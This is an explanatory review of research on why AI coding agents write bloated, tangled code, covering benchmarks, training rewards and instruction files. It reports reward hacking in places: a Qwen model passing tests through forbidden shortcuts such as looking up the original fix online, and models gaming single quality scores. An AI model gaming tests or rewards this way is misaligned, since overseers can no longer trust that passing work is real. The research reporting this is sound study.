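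The same models wrote code that was about as eroded as human code on one benchmark and usually far more eroded on the other. One likely reason is that a library's outline already settles much of its structure, so people had done part of the design. The models may also have seen the original libraries in training. Instructions also made a difference on SlopCodeBench, where asking for clean code reduced GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average.

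The comparison suggests that when agents design a program alone and aren't asked for quality, their code is much more tangled than the code in maintained projects. People often use agents this way, and dropbox_miner built k10s this way. But the comparison doesn't show that people would do better under the same conditions.

A high verbosity score is not always a fault. One of the human projects, the AI library transformers, scores 0.45, about the same as the agents' code. Its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of AI models, which accounts for most of the repetition.

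### Do newer models do better?

In the original tests, whether newer models did better seemed to depend on the company. Erosion fell with each version of OpenAI's models, from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.51 for GPT 5.4 and 0.49 for GPT 5.5. Anthropic's Claude models all scored between 0.70 and 0.76, and Opus 4.7 was slightly worse than Opus 4.5.

Orlanski compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3 Codex and wrote that Opus "copy-pastes and sprawls" while Codex "over-abstracts and deepens", although both produced huge functions.

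By late November 2026, the leaderboard included several models released since the summer. This table compares some of them with older ones. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons as it works.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
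| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Verbosity has clearly come down. GPT 6 Astra at extra-high effort scores 0.16, which is better than the average human project.

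Newer models repeat less code, but they still concentrate decisions in a few large functions, so erosion has not fallen in the same way. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Astra have the same erosion as Opus 4.5, and GPT 6 Sol has more. Extra effort lowers erosion considerably for Opus 5.5 and Astra but barely for Sol. Even the lowest new score, 0.47 for Fable 5.1, is close to GPT 5.5's and well above the human average of 0.34.

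Extra effort made the code tidier but also raised the price, with Opus 5.5 costing $0.99 per checkpoint at medium effort and $4.17 at extra high. It passed three fewer of the 196 checkpoints at the higher setting. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that the extra effort also made the code more correct.

The leaderboard does not compare model generations on equal terms, because the older models ran at high effort and the newer ones at medium or extra high. GPT 5.4 appears three times, with erosion scores of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51. The two lower scores match runs in which the developers had added instructions about quality, though the page does not label them that way. Either the published verbosity figures or their definitions are also wrong. Snorkel AI defines verbosity as covering every line that matches a wasteful pattern, so the verbosity score should be at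 least as high as the share of such lines, but it is lower in every row. For GPT 6 Astra at extra-high effort, the verbosity score is 0.16 and the share of such lines is 0.83.

### The claim that more capable models write worse code

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby concluded in *AI-Generated Smells* (May 2026) that as models become more capable, they generate "increasingly bloated and coupled code". This seems to contradict any claim that AI-generated code is improving. A code smell is a feature, such as a very long function, that often goes with poor design.

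Their first experiment gave five models 90 problems from programming contests. Each model wrote one answer per problem, with no chance to run it and fix mistakes. An automatic tool then counted the smells. These are the numbers of overlong functions it found under the simpler of two prompts:

| Author | Overlong functions |
|---|---|
| Qwen Coder, 480 billion parameters | 11 |
| Qwen Coder, 30 billion parameters | 7 |
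| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion parameters | 2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0 |
| People | 1 |

"More capable" here mostly means having more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about whether this year's models are better than last year's. The order also doesn't strictly follow ability, since the smaller Qwen model has more overlong functions than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

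Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby give a simpler explanation for their counts. On hard problems, the weaker models gave answers that were far from working and too short to contain an overlong function. The larger models tried to handle all the difficult cases, and their long functions were especially common in attempts that failed. The study therefore shows that models that try to handle more cases write more code. SlopCodeBench instead measures how complexity is distributed in a program after several rounds of changes.

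The second experiment is closer to real software. It used one model, the larger Qwen Coder, inside MetaGPT, which assigns roles such as architect and engineer to several AI agents. The system built five applications, including a Pacman game and an online bookstore, each at four levels of detail. The number of architectural smells correlated almost perfectly with the number of lines (0.94, where 1 is perfect).

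Both numbers are totals, and a program with ten times as many lines has more of almost everything. Larger programs would be worse if they had more smells per thousand lines, but the correlation doesn't show whether they did. The number of smells also did not differ detectably between the four levels, although with five programs at each level, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

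So the two headlines conflict less than they seem to. The study gives reason to expect that models that try to cover every case will write long functions. GPT 6 Sol's erosion score of 0.79 is consistent with that, but it isn't evidence of a trend across model generations.

Another benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, reports a "basic" solve rate, which ignores quality, and a "tasteful" one, which accounts for bloat and whether the change follows the project's practices. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a basic rate of 62.1 percent for Claude Opus 5, which it called a 40 percent improvement on Opus 4.8. In November, the newer Opus 5.5 had the best tasteful rate, at 39.3 percent. The figures come from different models and dates, but they suggest that even the best agents often solve a task in a way a maintainer would not want.

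### Checks against real projects

SlopCodeBench's programs are small and written from scratch. Two other benchmarks test agents on long sequences of changes to existing open-source projects, but they mostly measure whether the software keeps working.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks. Each task started from an old version of a Python project, and the agents worked towards the behaviour of a version that people had reached, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and another changed the code to meet them.

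Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression (a change that breaks something that used to work). Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so for more than half. Newer models from the same company always scored higher overall. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models, so the evidence for a steady decline is weaker here than in SlopCodeBench.

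Chen and colleagues also compared the models' code with the human version on tasks the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than people on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, a score based partly on cyclomatic complexity. This fits the pattern on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, where the newest models write individual lines well but still produce overly complex functions.

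In SWE-CI, all of the models changed fewer lines than people had, whereas Wang and colleagues found that many AI bug fixes were much longer than the human ones. This is probably because the tasks differ. A person and a model fixing a bug do the same job, but the human version in SWE-CI contains months of work, some of which no test required, while the agent had instructions to make only necessary changes. Chen and colleagues interpret the extra human lines as investment in better structure, but some of those lines may be other work.

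The second benchmark, *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was first called *EvoClaw*. It divides the history of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes, and tests agents in two ways. When agents start each milestone from code written by people, scores are above 80 percent. When they have to build each milestone on their own earlier work, the best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 38 percent. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score falls from 93 percent to 21 percent.

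The agents kept adding features at a nearly constant rate, but they also kept breaking old ones, and the breakages accumulated. Newer models did better here too. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 scored 36 percent, compared with 26 percent for Opus 4.5.

This is good evidence that agents have trouble building on their own work, but the scores come entirely from tests. An unfixed bug lowers later scores just as much in a short, tidy function as in a long, tangled one, so the drop from 80 percent to 38 percent cannot be attributed to over-complicated code.

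## Why agents write code this way

The tangled code that agents write has six plausible causes, all of which could be at work together. Each implies a different remedy, so trying a remedy is a good way to find out how much its cause matters.

| Proposed cause | What should help if the cause matters |
|---|---|
| Training rewards count only passing tests | Rewarding quality as well |
| Agents see only part of the code | Showing them the rest |
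| Restructuring is riskier than adding | Making it safer to restructure |
| Output costs a model almost nothing | Putting a price on length |
| Training text and graders favour such code | Different text, or different graders |
| Requests leave structure out | Asking for it |

### Rewards that count only passing tests

A coding model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. Its developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

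For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report from the Alibaba group that makes the Qwen models, describes how this works. The team takes a change that programmers made to a project on GitHub and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then returns the project to its state before the fix and gives the model the problem to solve. The reward depends on whether the tests pass with the model's solution.

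*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing reward "a standard recipe" for training software agents. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends test results as the main reward for fixing reported problems whenever a project has tests. *RLPF* (2026), a paper on training models to write faster code, says most rewards still only separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

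Suppose a task asks for a function that averages a product's ratings. One attempt might look like this:

```python
def average(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Another might look like this:

```python
def average(ratings):
    if ratings is None:
        return 0
    if len(ratings) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Given the ratings 4 and 5, both functions return 4.5. If the hidden tests use only lists like that, both attempts pass and each earn 1 point. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If the model made four attempts and only these two passed, the average is 0.5, so each passing attempt is 0.5 above it. Training therefore reinforces the short function and the long one equally.

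Now suppose one hidden test supplies an empty list and expects 0. The short function tries to divide by zero and crashes. The long one passes because it checks for an empty list, but training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the check for `None`, which no test used. If one task in ten has a test like this, the short style averages 0.9 points per task and the long style averages 1. Extra checks can also lose points, because some tests require a function to reject bad input with an error. But the checks raise the average score if tests more often require a function to handle odd input than to reject it.

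An agent can't easily find out which checks its code needs. It doesn't see the hidden tests, and its own tests are a poor substitute. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test an agent writes for its own fix accepts many incorrect fixes. A few extra checks take little effort to add and may prevent a failure that the agent's own tests would miss.

The Qwen Team acknowledges that a repair of the root cause and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass the tests, and that a yes-or-no reward scores them the same. One of the team's experiments shows how strongly such a reward can shape behaviour. After training without monitoring, a Qwen model passed the tests by taking forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online, in an average of 28.6 percent of all attempts across three benchmarks. When the team penalised the shortcuts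 during training, the figure fell to 0.6 percent. Cheating is a different fault from tangled code, but a reward based only on passing the tests discourages neither.

These accounts come from Alibaba, Tencent and university researchers. Applying them to Claude or GPT models means assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI score code similarly.

### What happens when the reward includes quality

The most informative experiment is in *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026). The researchers planted small bugs, such as a reversed comparison, in short, correct Python functions. They therefore knew the smallest possible repair and could measure how much more a model changed.

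Their measure counts tokens, the words and symbols of the code. If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, that repair changes 0.01 of the function. A model that replaces 21 tokens changes 0.21 of the function, so its excess edit is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

Zhu, Lim and Kan trained a small Qwen model to repair such bugs, using this reward:

- if the tests pass, 0.1 minus the excess edit
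- if the tests fail, −0.2

The repair with an excess of 0.20 would score −0.10, which is still better than failing. A repair with an excess above 0.3 would score worse than one that failed.

They then compared this with a reward for correctness alone, testing the model on kinds of bug that were not in its training:

| Reward | Bugs fixed | Average excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
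| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The complexity score here is cognitive complexity, which counts branches and loops and adds extra points for nested ones. Penalizing excess code during training removed about three quarters of it, and the model fixed slightly more bugs. The effect carried over to real bugs in Java programs, where the average repair shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3. The model fixed only about 7 percent of those bugs, with or without the training.

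This is good evidence that rewarding only correctness doesn't remove unnecessary code. It doesn't show that the reward caused the unnecessary code, because the table compares two rewards with each other and not with the model before training.

Choosing the quality score is also difficult. When Zhu, Lim and Kan tried a reward that combined edit size with cognitive complexity, the average added complexity was 0.769, higher than with the reward for correctness alone. They suspect the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs.

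Other attempts to reward quality are harder to interpret. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes training the company's Lumen Outpost model with penalties for needless branching, duplication, dead code and departures from a project's conventions. It reports that the model scored 5.6 points, or about 28 percent, higher on a test called Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it was trained from. But Cosine is reporting on its own product, and the gain includes the effects of anything else the model learned in training.

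*Orchard* (2026), an open-source project for training agents, used an AI judge to score how its agents worked. Only 15 percent of the score depended on whether the fix was minimal and addressed the root cause, and the other 85 percent depended on how well the agent tested its own work. The score for the fix rose during training, but the same judge also supplied the reward, so the model may have learned to get higher scores without writing better fixes.

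Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that when training optimises a single automatic quality score, models learn to game it, sometimes by writing trivial code. Kadam also directly compared generating several answers and keeping the best with much more complex techniques that retrain the model. The retraining techniques did clearly better only on the number of issues found by an automatic code checker, which was also the source of the training signal.

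The reward for correctness probably isn't the whole explanation, because models differ so much. Zhu, Lim and Kan also gave their planted bugs to leading commercial models. With extended reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 had an average excess edit of 0.33 and fixed 77 percent of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.7 had an average of 0.07 and fixed 92 percent. Either the companies use different rewards or something other than the reward matters a lot.

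### A partial view of the repository

An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and in a large project it opens only some of the files. If the project already has a function for calculating discounts but the agent never opens that file, it will write another one. It also usually starts without the reasoning behind earlier work. A programmer who wrote a function last week may remember planning to split it when a third case arrived. An agent starting a new session sees only a function with two branches, and the smallest change that works is to add a third.

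*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers wrote 75 series of five requests, and each series used an established Python library. As in SlopCodeBench, only the agent's earlier code carried over from one request to the next. The reference solution for each request called certain existing functions, some from the library and some from the agent's earlier work. The researchers recorded which of these functions the agent read and which it used.

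These are averages over four models, each in two harnesses:

| | First measured request | Fifth request |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions it reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own relevant functions it reused | 83.9% | 69.1% |
| Series in which it had rewritten existing logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The agents read far less of the library as the work went on, but their reuse of library functions barely changed. This suggests that reading less was not the main cause of duplication, since it should have sharply reduced reuse too. Ma and colleagues think the agents kept using the functions by copying calls from their own earlier code.

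The agents' reuse of their own functions fell, even though every combination of model and harness opened at least 98.9 percent of the relevant ones. So the agents often rewrote logic that already existed in a function they had read.

Another experiment varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, was told about its earlier work. The request included either nothing about that work, a short list of the functions with descriptions, or their complete source code.

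| Information in the request | Own functions reused |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| List of functions | 67.8% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% |

Supplying all the code helped no more than supplying none. Supplying the list of functions more than doubled reuse, but the request with the list was also the only one that encouraged the agent to reuse them, so some of the gain may come from that encouragement.

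Agents were more likely to reuse library functions they had read, so part of the problem is that they see only some of the code. But some of the missed reuse may be harmless, because a solution can be good without calling the same functions as the reference solution. Because every request began a fresh session, the experiment can't measure how losing the earlier reasoning affects the code, but a comparison between fresh and continuing sessions could.

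All three versions passed between 70 and 72 percent of the tests, so a reward based on tests would have given the agent almost no reason to prefer the version with the least duplication.

### Restructuring is riskier than adding

Adding a branch to a function usually leaves its existing paths unchanged, so tests of earlier behaviour should still pass, but reorganising the function changes code that those tests rely on.

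Suppose each existing function that an agent edits has a 2 percent chance of breaking an old test. If the agent adds a branch to one function, the risk is 2 percent. If it reorganises ten functions, the risk that at least one test breaks is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the agent gets no reward if any test breaks and no extra reward for tidier structure. A model trained this way could learn to avoid restructuring even in projects where it would be safe.

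The numbers are invented, but some observations fit the idea. On SlopCodeBench, agents kept adding to functions that were already complex. Orlanski and colleagues found that the amount of code changed at each step, relative to the size of the program, fell from 97.4 percent near the start to 29.5 percent near the end. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because an addition of the same size is a smaller share of a bigger program.

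*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer's account on a New York University website, describes building a tool to analyse code, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. When asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could often find it, but would then say that fixing the cause was a lot of work and that it preferred the simplest fix, which handled only the particular case. It cited effort rather than risk, although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the real cause.

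The planted-bug experiment suggests that agents don't over-complicate code to avoid risk, since an agent avoiding risk would change as little as possible. For one bug that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, although the five tests required none of the additions. Zhu, Lim and Kan also looked at the 530 working repairs by five leading models that went furthest beyond the smallest fix. In 63 percent of them, the model had solved the task again in its own way instead of repairing the existing code.

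The two patterns may be compatible. The planted bugs were in functions of about ten lines that nothing else depended on, so rewriting one was fairly safe. In a large program, rewriting a function can break code in other files. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could check it by giving agents the same change in two versions of a project, one where many other parts depend on the function and one where none do.

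### Output that costs almost nothing

Programmers often write a shared function because they are tired of typing the same code. A model doesn't get tired, and generating each extra line costs the user very little.

At six lines each, the seven pairs of option-reading branches in Claude Opus 4.7's resource-management tool come to about 42 lines. One small function could have handled both ways of typing every option:

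```python
def read_option(argv, i):
    name, equals, value = argv[i].partition("=")
    if equals:
        return name, value, i + 1
    return name, argv[i + 1], i + 2
```

A person would probably have written something like this by the third or fourth option, if only out of boredom.

Agents may duplicate functions more because finding existing code takes work than because writing new code is easy. To call an existing function, an agent first has to search the project for it and read it, while it can write a new one straight away. The ease of writing code explains why nothing stops an agent from adding another copy, but not why it would choose a copy over a call, which is even shorter.

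The reuse experiment gives this some support. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash opened about 45 files per request and reused the most library code, between 69 and 76 percent of the relevant functions. Qwen3.7-plus opened between 14 and 22 files and reused about half. But the relationship is loose, since GLM-5.3 opened more files than GPT-5.6 Terra and reused less code.

Typing was never much of a barrier for people either, because they can copy and paste. Most of the human projects in the SlopCodeBench comparison also became more verbose over time.

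The reward that penalised edit size made the model's repairs much smaller. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether agents write too much code because producing it takes them little effort. It shows that models respond to a penalty on length, but it can't separate ease of output from the training reward as a cause, because the penalty was part of the reward.

### Training text and graders

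Models learn from code that people wrote, much of it in a hurry. The New York University account suggests that models may pick up "pragmatic patching" from this code, because tight deadlines and unclear requirements shape so much real software.

In *Free Idea*, the programmer Kent Beck argues that developers should train models on sequences of changes instead of finished code. A careful programmer may rearrange a program so that a new feature will fit, then add it. The finished file doesn't show those two steps, so a model trained only on the file can learn what tidy code looks like without learning the steps that produce it. Beck finds agents "astonishingly bad at safe sequencing", but he calls his proposal speculation.

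No one has tested either idea by training similar models on different text. The code in those human projects was also much less verbose than the agents' code, so agents are not simply reproducing code like that. However, training data includes far more than well-maintained projects.

The evidence about graders is better. Besides tests, developers train models on judgements of which of two answers is better. People make some of these judgements, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict them and then scores new answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), people tend to choose longer answers, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Models trained with these reward models then write longer answers.

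That finding concerns text in general. Kadam points out that the studies behind this explanation did not look at code quality directly. Neither did the evidence that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) is more directly relevant. It reports that some rewards combining several scores made a model's output longer but not more accurate.

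The most direct evidence that the choice of grader can make code longer comes from the Qwen Team's work on web pages. Tests can't measure whether a page looks good, so the team used AI judges. Models trained with judges that scored a page from its source code and screenshots learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour, because this raised their scores. The team then built a judge that also used recordings of a program clicking the page's buttons and filling in its forms. With that judge, the length of the code stayed stable and the pages scored higher on the test tasks.

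Human experts seem to prefer the leaner version when they look closely. Luo and colleagues asked developers to rate agents' work, some of which involved unnecessary precautions. The developers would have accepted 38 percent of that work without changes, compared with 78 percent of the rest. In the planted-bug study, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with less unnecessary editing 95 percent of the time.

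If graders are part of the cause, AI judges and people who grade quickly are the most likely to be responsible. A grader who sees the answer without the rest of the project can't know that a function already exists or that a failure can't happen, so extra checks may look careful.

### Requests that leave structure out

People usually ask an agent for a feature or a fix, and seldom say how the code should be organised. Most of their complaints are also about whether the agent did what they asked. The Qwen Team analysed about 125,000 sessions between professional engineers at the company and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20 percent of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction and 3.5 percent approval. Of the complaints, 57 percent were about errors in execution and 21 percent about misunderstood requests. Training a model on feedback like this would mostly teach it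 to understand requests and carry them out correctly.

The wording of a request affects the code that models write. Zhu, Lim and Kan first asked models to "Fix and complete my function," then repeated the task with an added instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. With that instruction, the average excess edit fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in all 50 combinations of model and settings they tried. The share of bugs the models fixed also rose by 2.3 percentage points. When Orlanski and colleagues asked agents on SlopCodeBench for clean code, the agents wrote code that was less eroded.

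So the request matters, but asking the models to avoid the excess still left two thirds of it. A vague request also doesn't explain why a model writes more code rather than less. Zhu, Lim and Kan suggest that models treat a request for a repair as a request for robust code. In 64 percent of the 530 largest rewrites, the model had added broad checks or fallbacks. But those rewrites were only about 6 percent of all working repairs, and nearly a third of working repairs were no larger than the smallest fix.

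Models also succeeded more often on these bugs when they changed less, which is some evidence against the idea that extra checks protect against failure. The checks may still have helped in training, on tasks where the hidden tests covered more unusual input.

### Whether agents can't design well or just don't

The evidence mostly suggests that agents can write less unnecessary code but don't by default. Adding a few words to the prompt reduced the excess in every setting. More capable models weren't reliably better. Among Qwen models, the excess edit rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Extended reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others.

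Zhu, Lim and Kan also tried training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The largest set they tried reduced the excess to 0.051, compared with 0.050 for full training. They conclude that making small edits is mostly a preference and not a new skill.

But repairing a ten-line function involves almost no design. Architecture requires an agent to decide which parts a program should have and to notice when a new requirement no longer fits them. The New York University account suggests that agents are better at carrying out a good design than at finding one. When the programmer asked for the most general solution, the agent's answers were unsatisfying. It once said the problem was a fundamental limitation of the method, although the programmer could think of a better approach. When the programmer described such an approach in broad terms, the agent implemented it well.

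That is one person's experience with a model from late 2025, and models have become more capable since. When Kadam compared thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code, which suggests that at least some of the problem was limited ability.

An agent's first version of a program is not a fair test of its design ability. In SlopCodeBench's code-search task, an agent that prepared for pattern matching at the first checkpoint would have been guessing, and a wrong guess would have added a needless layer. By the third checkpoint, the agent knows that the old design no longer fits. Orlanski and colleagues found that asking for clean code gave agents a better starting point on the benchmark's tasks but had little effect on how quickly the code got worse. If agents wrote poorly structured code only by default, the request should have slowed the decline as well.

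## What instructions and automatic checks can do

Programmers often complain that coding agents ignore the architecture they are given. Unlike k10s, Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has an architecture, and its instruction file describes it. General utilities are in a bottom layer called base, the main application is in a top layer called workbench, and lower layers may not depend on higher ones.

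*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking an agent for a function that puts file paths into a standard form. The code that needs the function is in the workbench layer, so the agent may put the function there too. It works and passes its tests, but it is a general utility and belongs in the base layer. If a layer below workbench later needs the same function, it can't use this one, and the next agent will have to move it or write another copy.

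The example is invented, but Sharma also questioned an agent about similar tasks and found that it did not reliably apply the file's rules. Sharma suggests that the agent may overlook the rule, or may give more weight to the code in front of it and to finishing the task. A rule can also fail to reach the model.

### How a rule reaches the model

An instruction file is ordinary text that the harness adds to the model's input. According to Anthropic, when a session starts, Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md files in its working folder and the folders above it. It sends them to the model as a user message, right after the harness's standing instructions. A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder loads only when the model reads other files there.

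The model therefore receives the rules as more text to consider alongside the request and the code. Anthropic's documentation describes them as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using a hook, a small program that runs before each action, to block anything the agent must never do.

Some rules never reach the agent because they are in the wrong file. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, describes an agent called Hermes that looks for several file names in a fixed order and loads only the first it finds. If a project has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, Hermes loads only the AGENTS.md. Agents also often miss rules kept in a separate document. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents worked on projects with a written policy on AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy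 file in 12 of 347 runs.

### Whether long files crowd rules out

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether agents miss rules in long configuration files. The experiment used 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tested one easily checked rule, which required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the agents never wrote this comment.

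McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, changed the rule's position, and spread the instructions over several files. Some sessions also had another file with a rule against comments inside functions. None of these changes had a detectable effect.

Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by about 5.6 percent. At that rate, an agent that starts with a 95 percent chance of following the rule would have about a 91 percent chance ten functions later. The actual decline was less even, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the results.

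Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that a team at OpenAI had a worse experience with long files. Its one big AGENTS.md crowded out the task and the code and soon filled up with outdated rules, so the team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) also says that agents follow instructions less well as instructions accumulate.

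These accounts may be compatible. McMillan measured whether agents still followed one trivial rule when it was surrounded by a lot of other text, whereas a real project may expect an agent to apply dozens of rules at once, some of which take judgement. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 repositories, in which instruction files grew by an average of 226 percent over their lifetimes.

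An outdated instruction file can do harm because agents often follow it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu gave Claude Code and Codex instruction files that no longer matched the code, and the agents followed the file in about 90 percent of their choices. Adding one sentence to counter this raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. So nearby code does not always outweigh a written rule, and if a project changes its architecture without updating the file, agents may write new code for the old architecture.

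### Design rules that nobody wrote down

Many of a project's design rules exist only in old discussions between programmers. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to extract such rules from code review comments. After people checked the results, the researchers had 1,787 design constraints for 495 real issues in six open-source projects.

One constraint comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When one part of a program is using a file, it can lock the file so that other parts wait. Here is a simplified version of a function that tries to take the lock:

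```python
def lock(f):
    try:
        fcntl.flock(f, fcntl.LOCK_EX | fcntl.LOCK_NB)
        return True
    except BlockingIOError:
        return False
```

The constraint is to catch only `BlockingIOError`, which means that something else has the lock. The agents' version caught `OSError`, which also covers many other failures. If the system ran out of locks, the agents' function would return `False`, as if another part of the program were using the file. A test that tries to lock a file twice would pass with either version.

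Yu and colleagues had several agents fix the issues. Three AI models then voted on whether each fix respected the constraints that applied to it. The models' verdicts matched those of human experts in 80.8 percent of a sample.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results on the harder of two sets of issues, passing the tests on 42.7 percent of them. Half of its fixes met every constraint that applied, 37.2 percent broke at least one, and no constraint applied to the rest. On the easier set, agents passed the tests on at least 70 percent of issues, but only 33 to 43 percent of their fixes met every applicable constraint. Fixes that passed the tests were hardly more likely to meet the constraints than fixes that failed.

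Yu and colleagues report that when fixes passed the tests but violated constraints, the violations often concerned error handling, security checks and boundaries that keep code maintainable, though they do not rank the violations by type. On the harder set, four models broke 377 different constraints between them. All four broke the same 35 of these.

The agents had not seen the constraints, so these results do not show them disobeying instructions. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues gave the agents the constraints for each issue and told them to revise their fixes. The share of fixes that broke a constraint fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9 to 35.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All but one of the models passed fewer tests after revising.

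So most of the violations remained even when an agent had a short list of exactly the relevant rules. In some of these cases, the agent followed the rule only partly. For example, one rule required an agent to reuse the project's own functions for finding minimum and maximum values. The agent used them but also wrote its own version, which still ran in some cases.

The models all date from 2025, and there is no human score for comparison. Yu and colleagues noticed that some human-written fixes the projects had accepted also broke constraints, so a perfect score may be unrealistic.

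### Whether instruction files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without instruction files on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised costs by up to 19 percent, and agents using them solved 2.4 percent more tasks on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Files written by an AI model raised costs by 20 to 23 percent and, if anything, slightly lowered the success rate.

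The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of a project's folder structure did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

Other experiments disagree about both cost and success. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) had Codex redo real changes to projects. According to later papers, its runs were shorter and produced less output with an AGENTS.md file. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rules raised an agent's success on a set of bug fixes by 13.8 percentage points, but that random rules helped as much as ones chosen by experts. The rules that helped individually were prohibitions. If random rules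 work as well as good ones, a higher success rate doesn't prove that a project's rules are right.

All of these studies measured success, cost or speed. An instruction file could keep an agent within a project's architecture without changing any of those measures. Agents seem to follow a rule more reliably when it names something definite, such as a tool or a comment, than when they have to work out what the rule means for the code at hand. However, this comparison draws on separate studies that used different models and tasks.

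### A better start and a slower decline

SlopCodeBench measures the code itself. Orlanski and colleagues ran three OpenAI models with the standard prompt and two others. The "anti-slop" prompt listed wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, and the "plan-first" prompt required a written plan before any code.

| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
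| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
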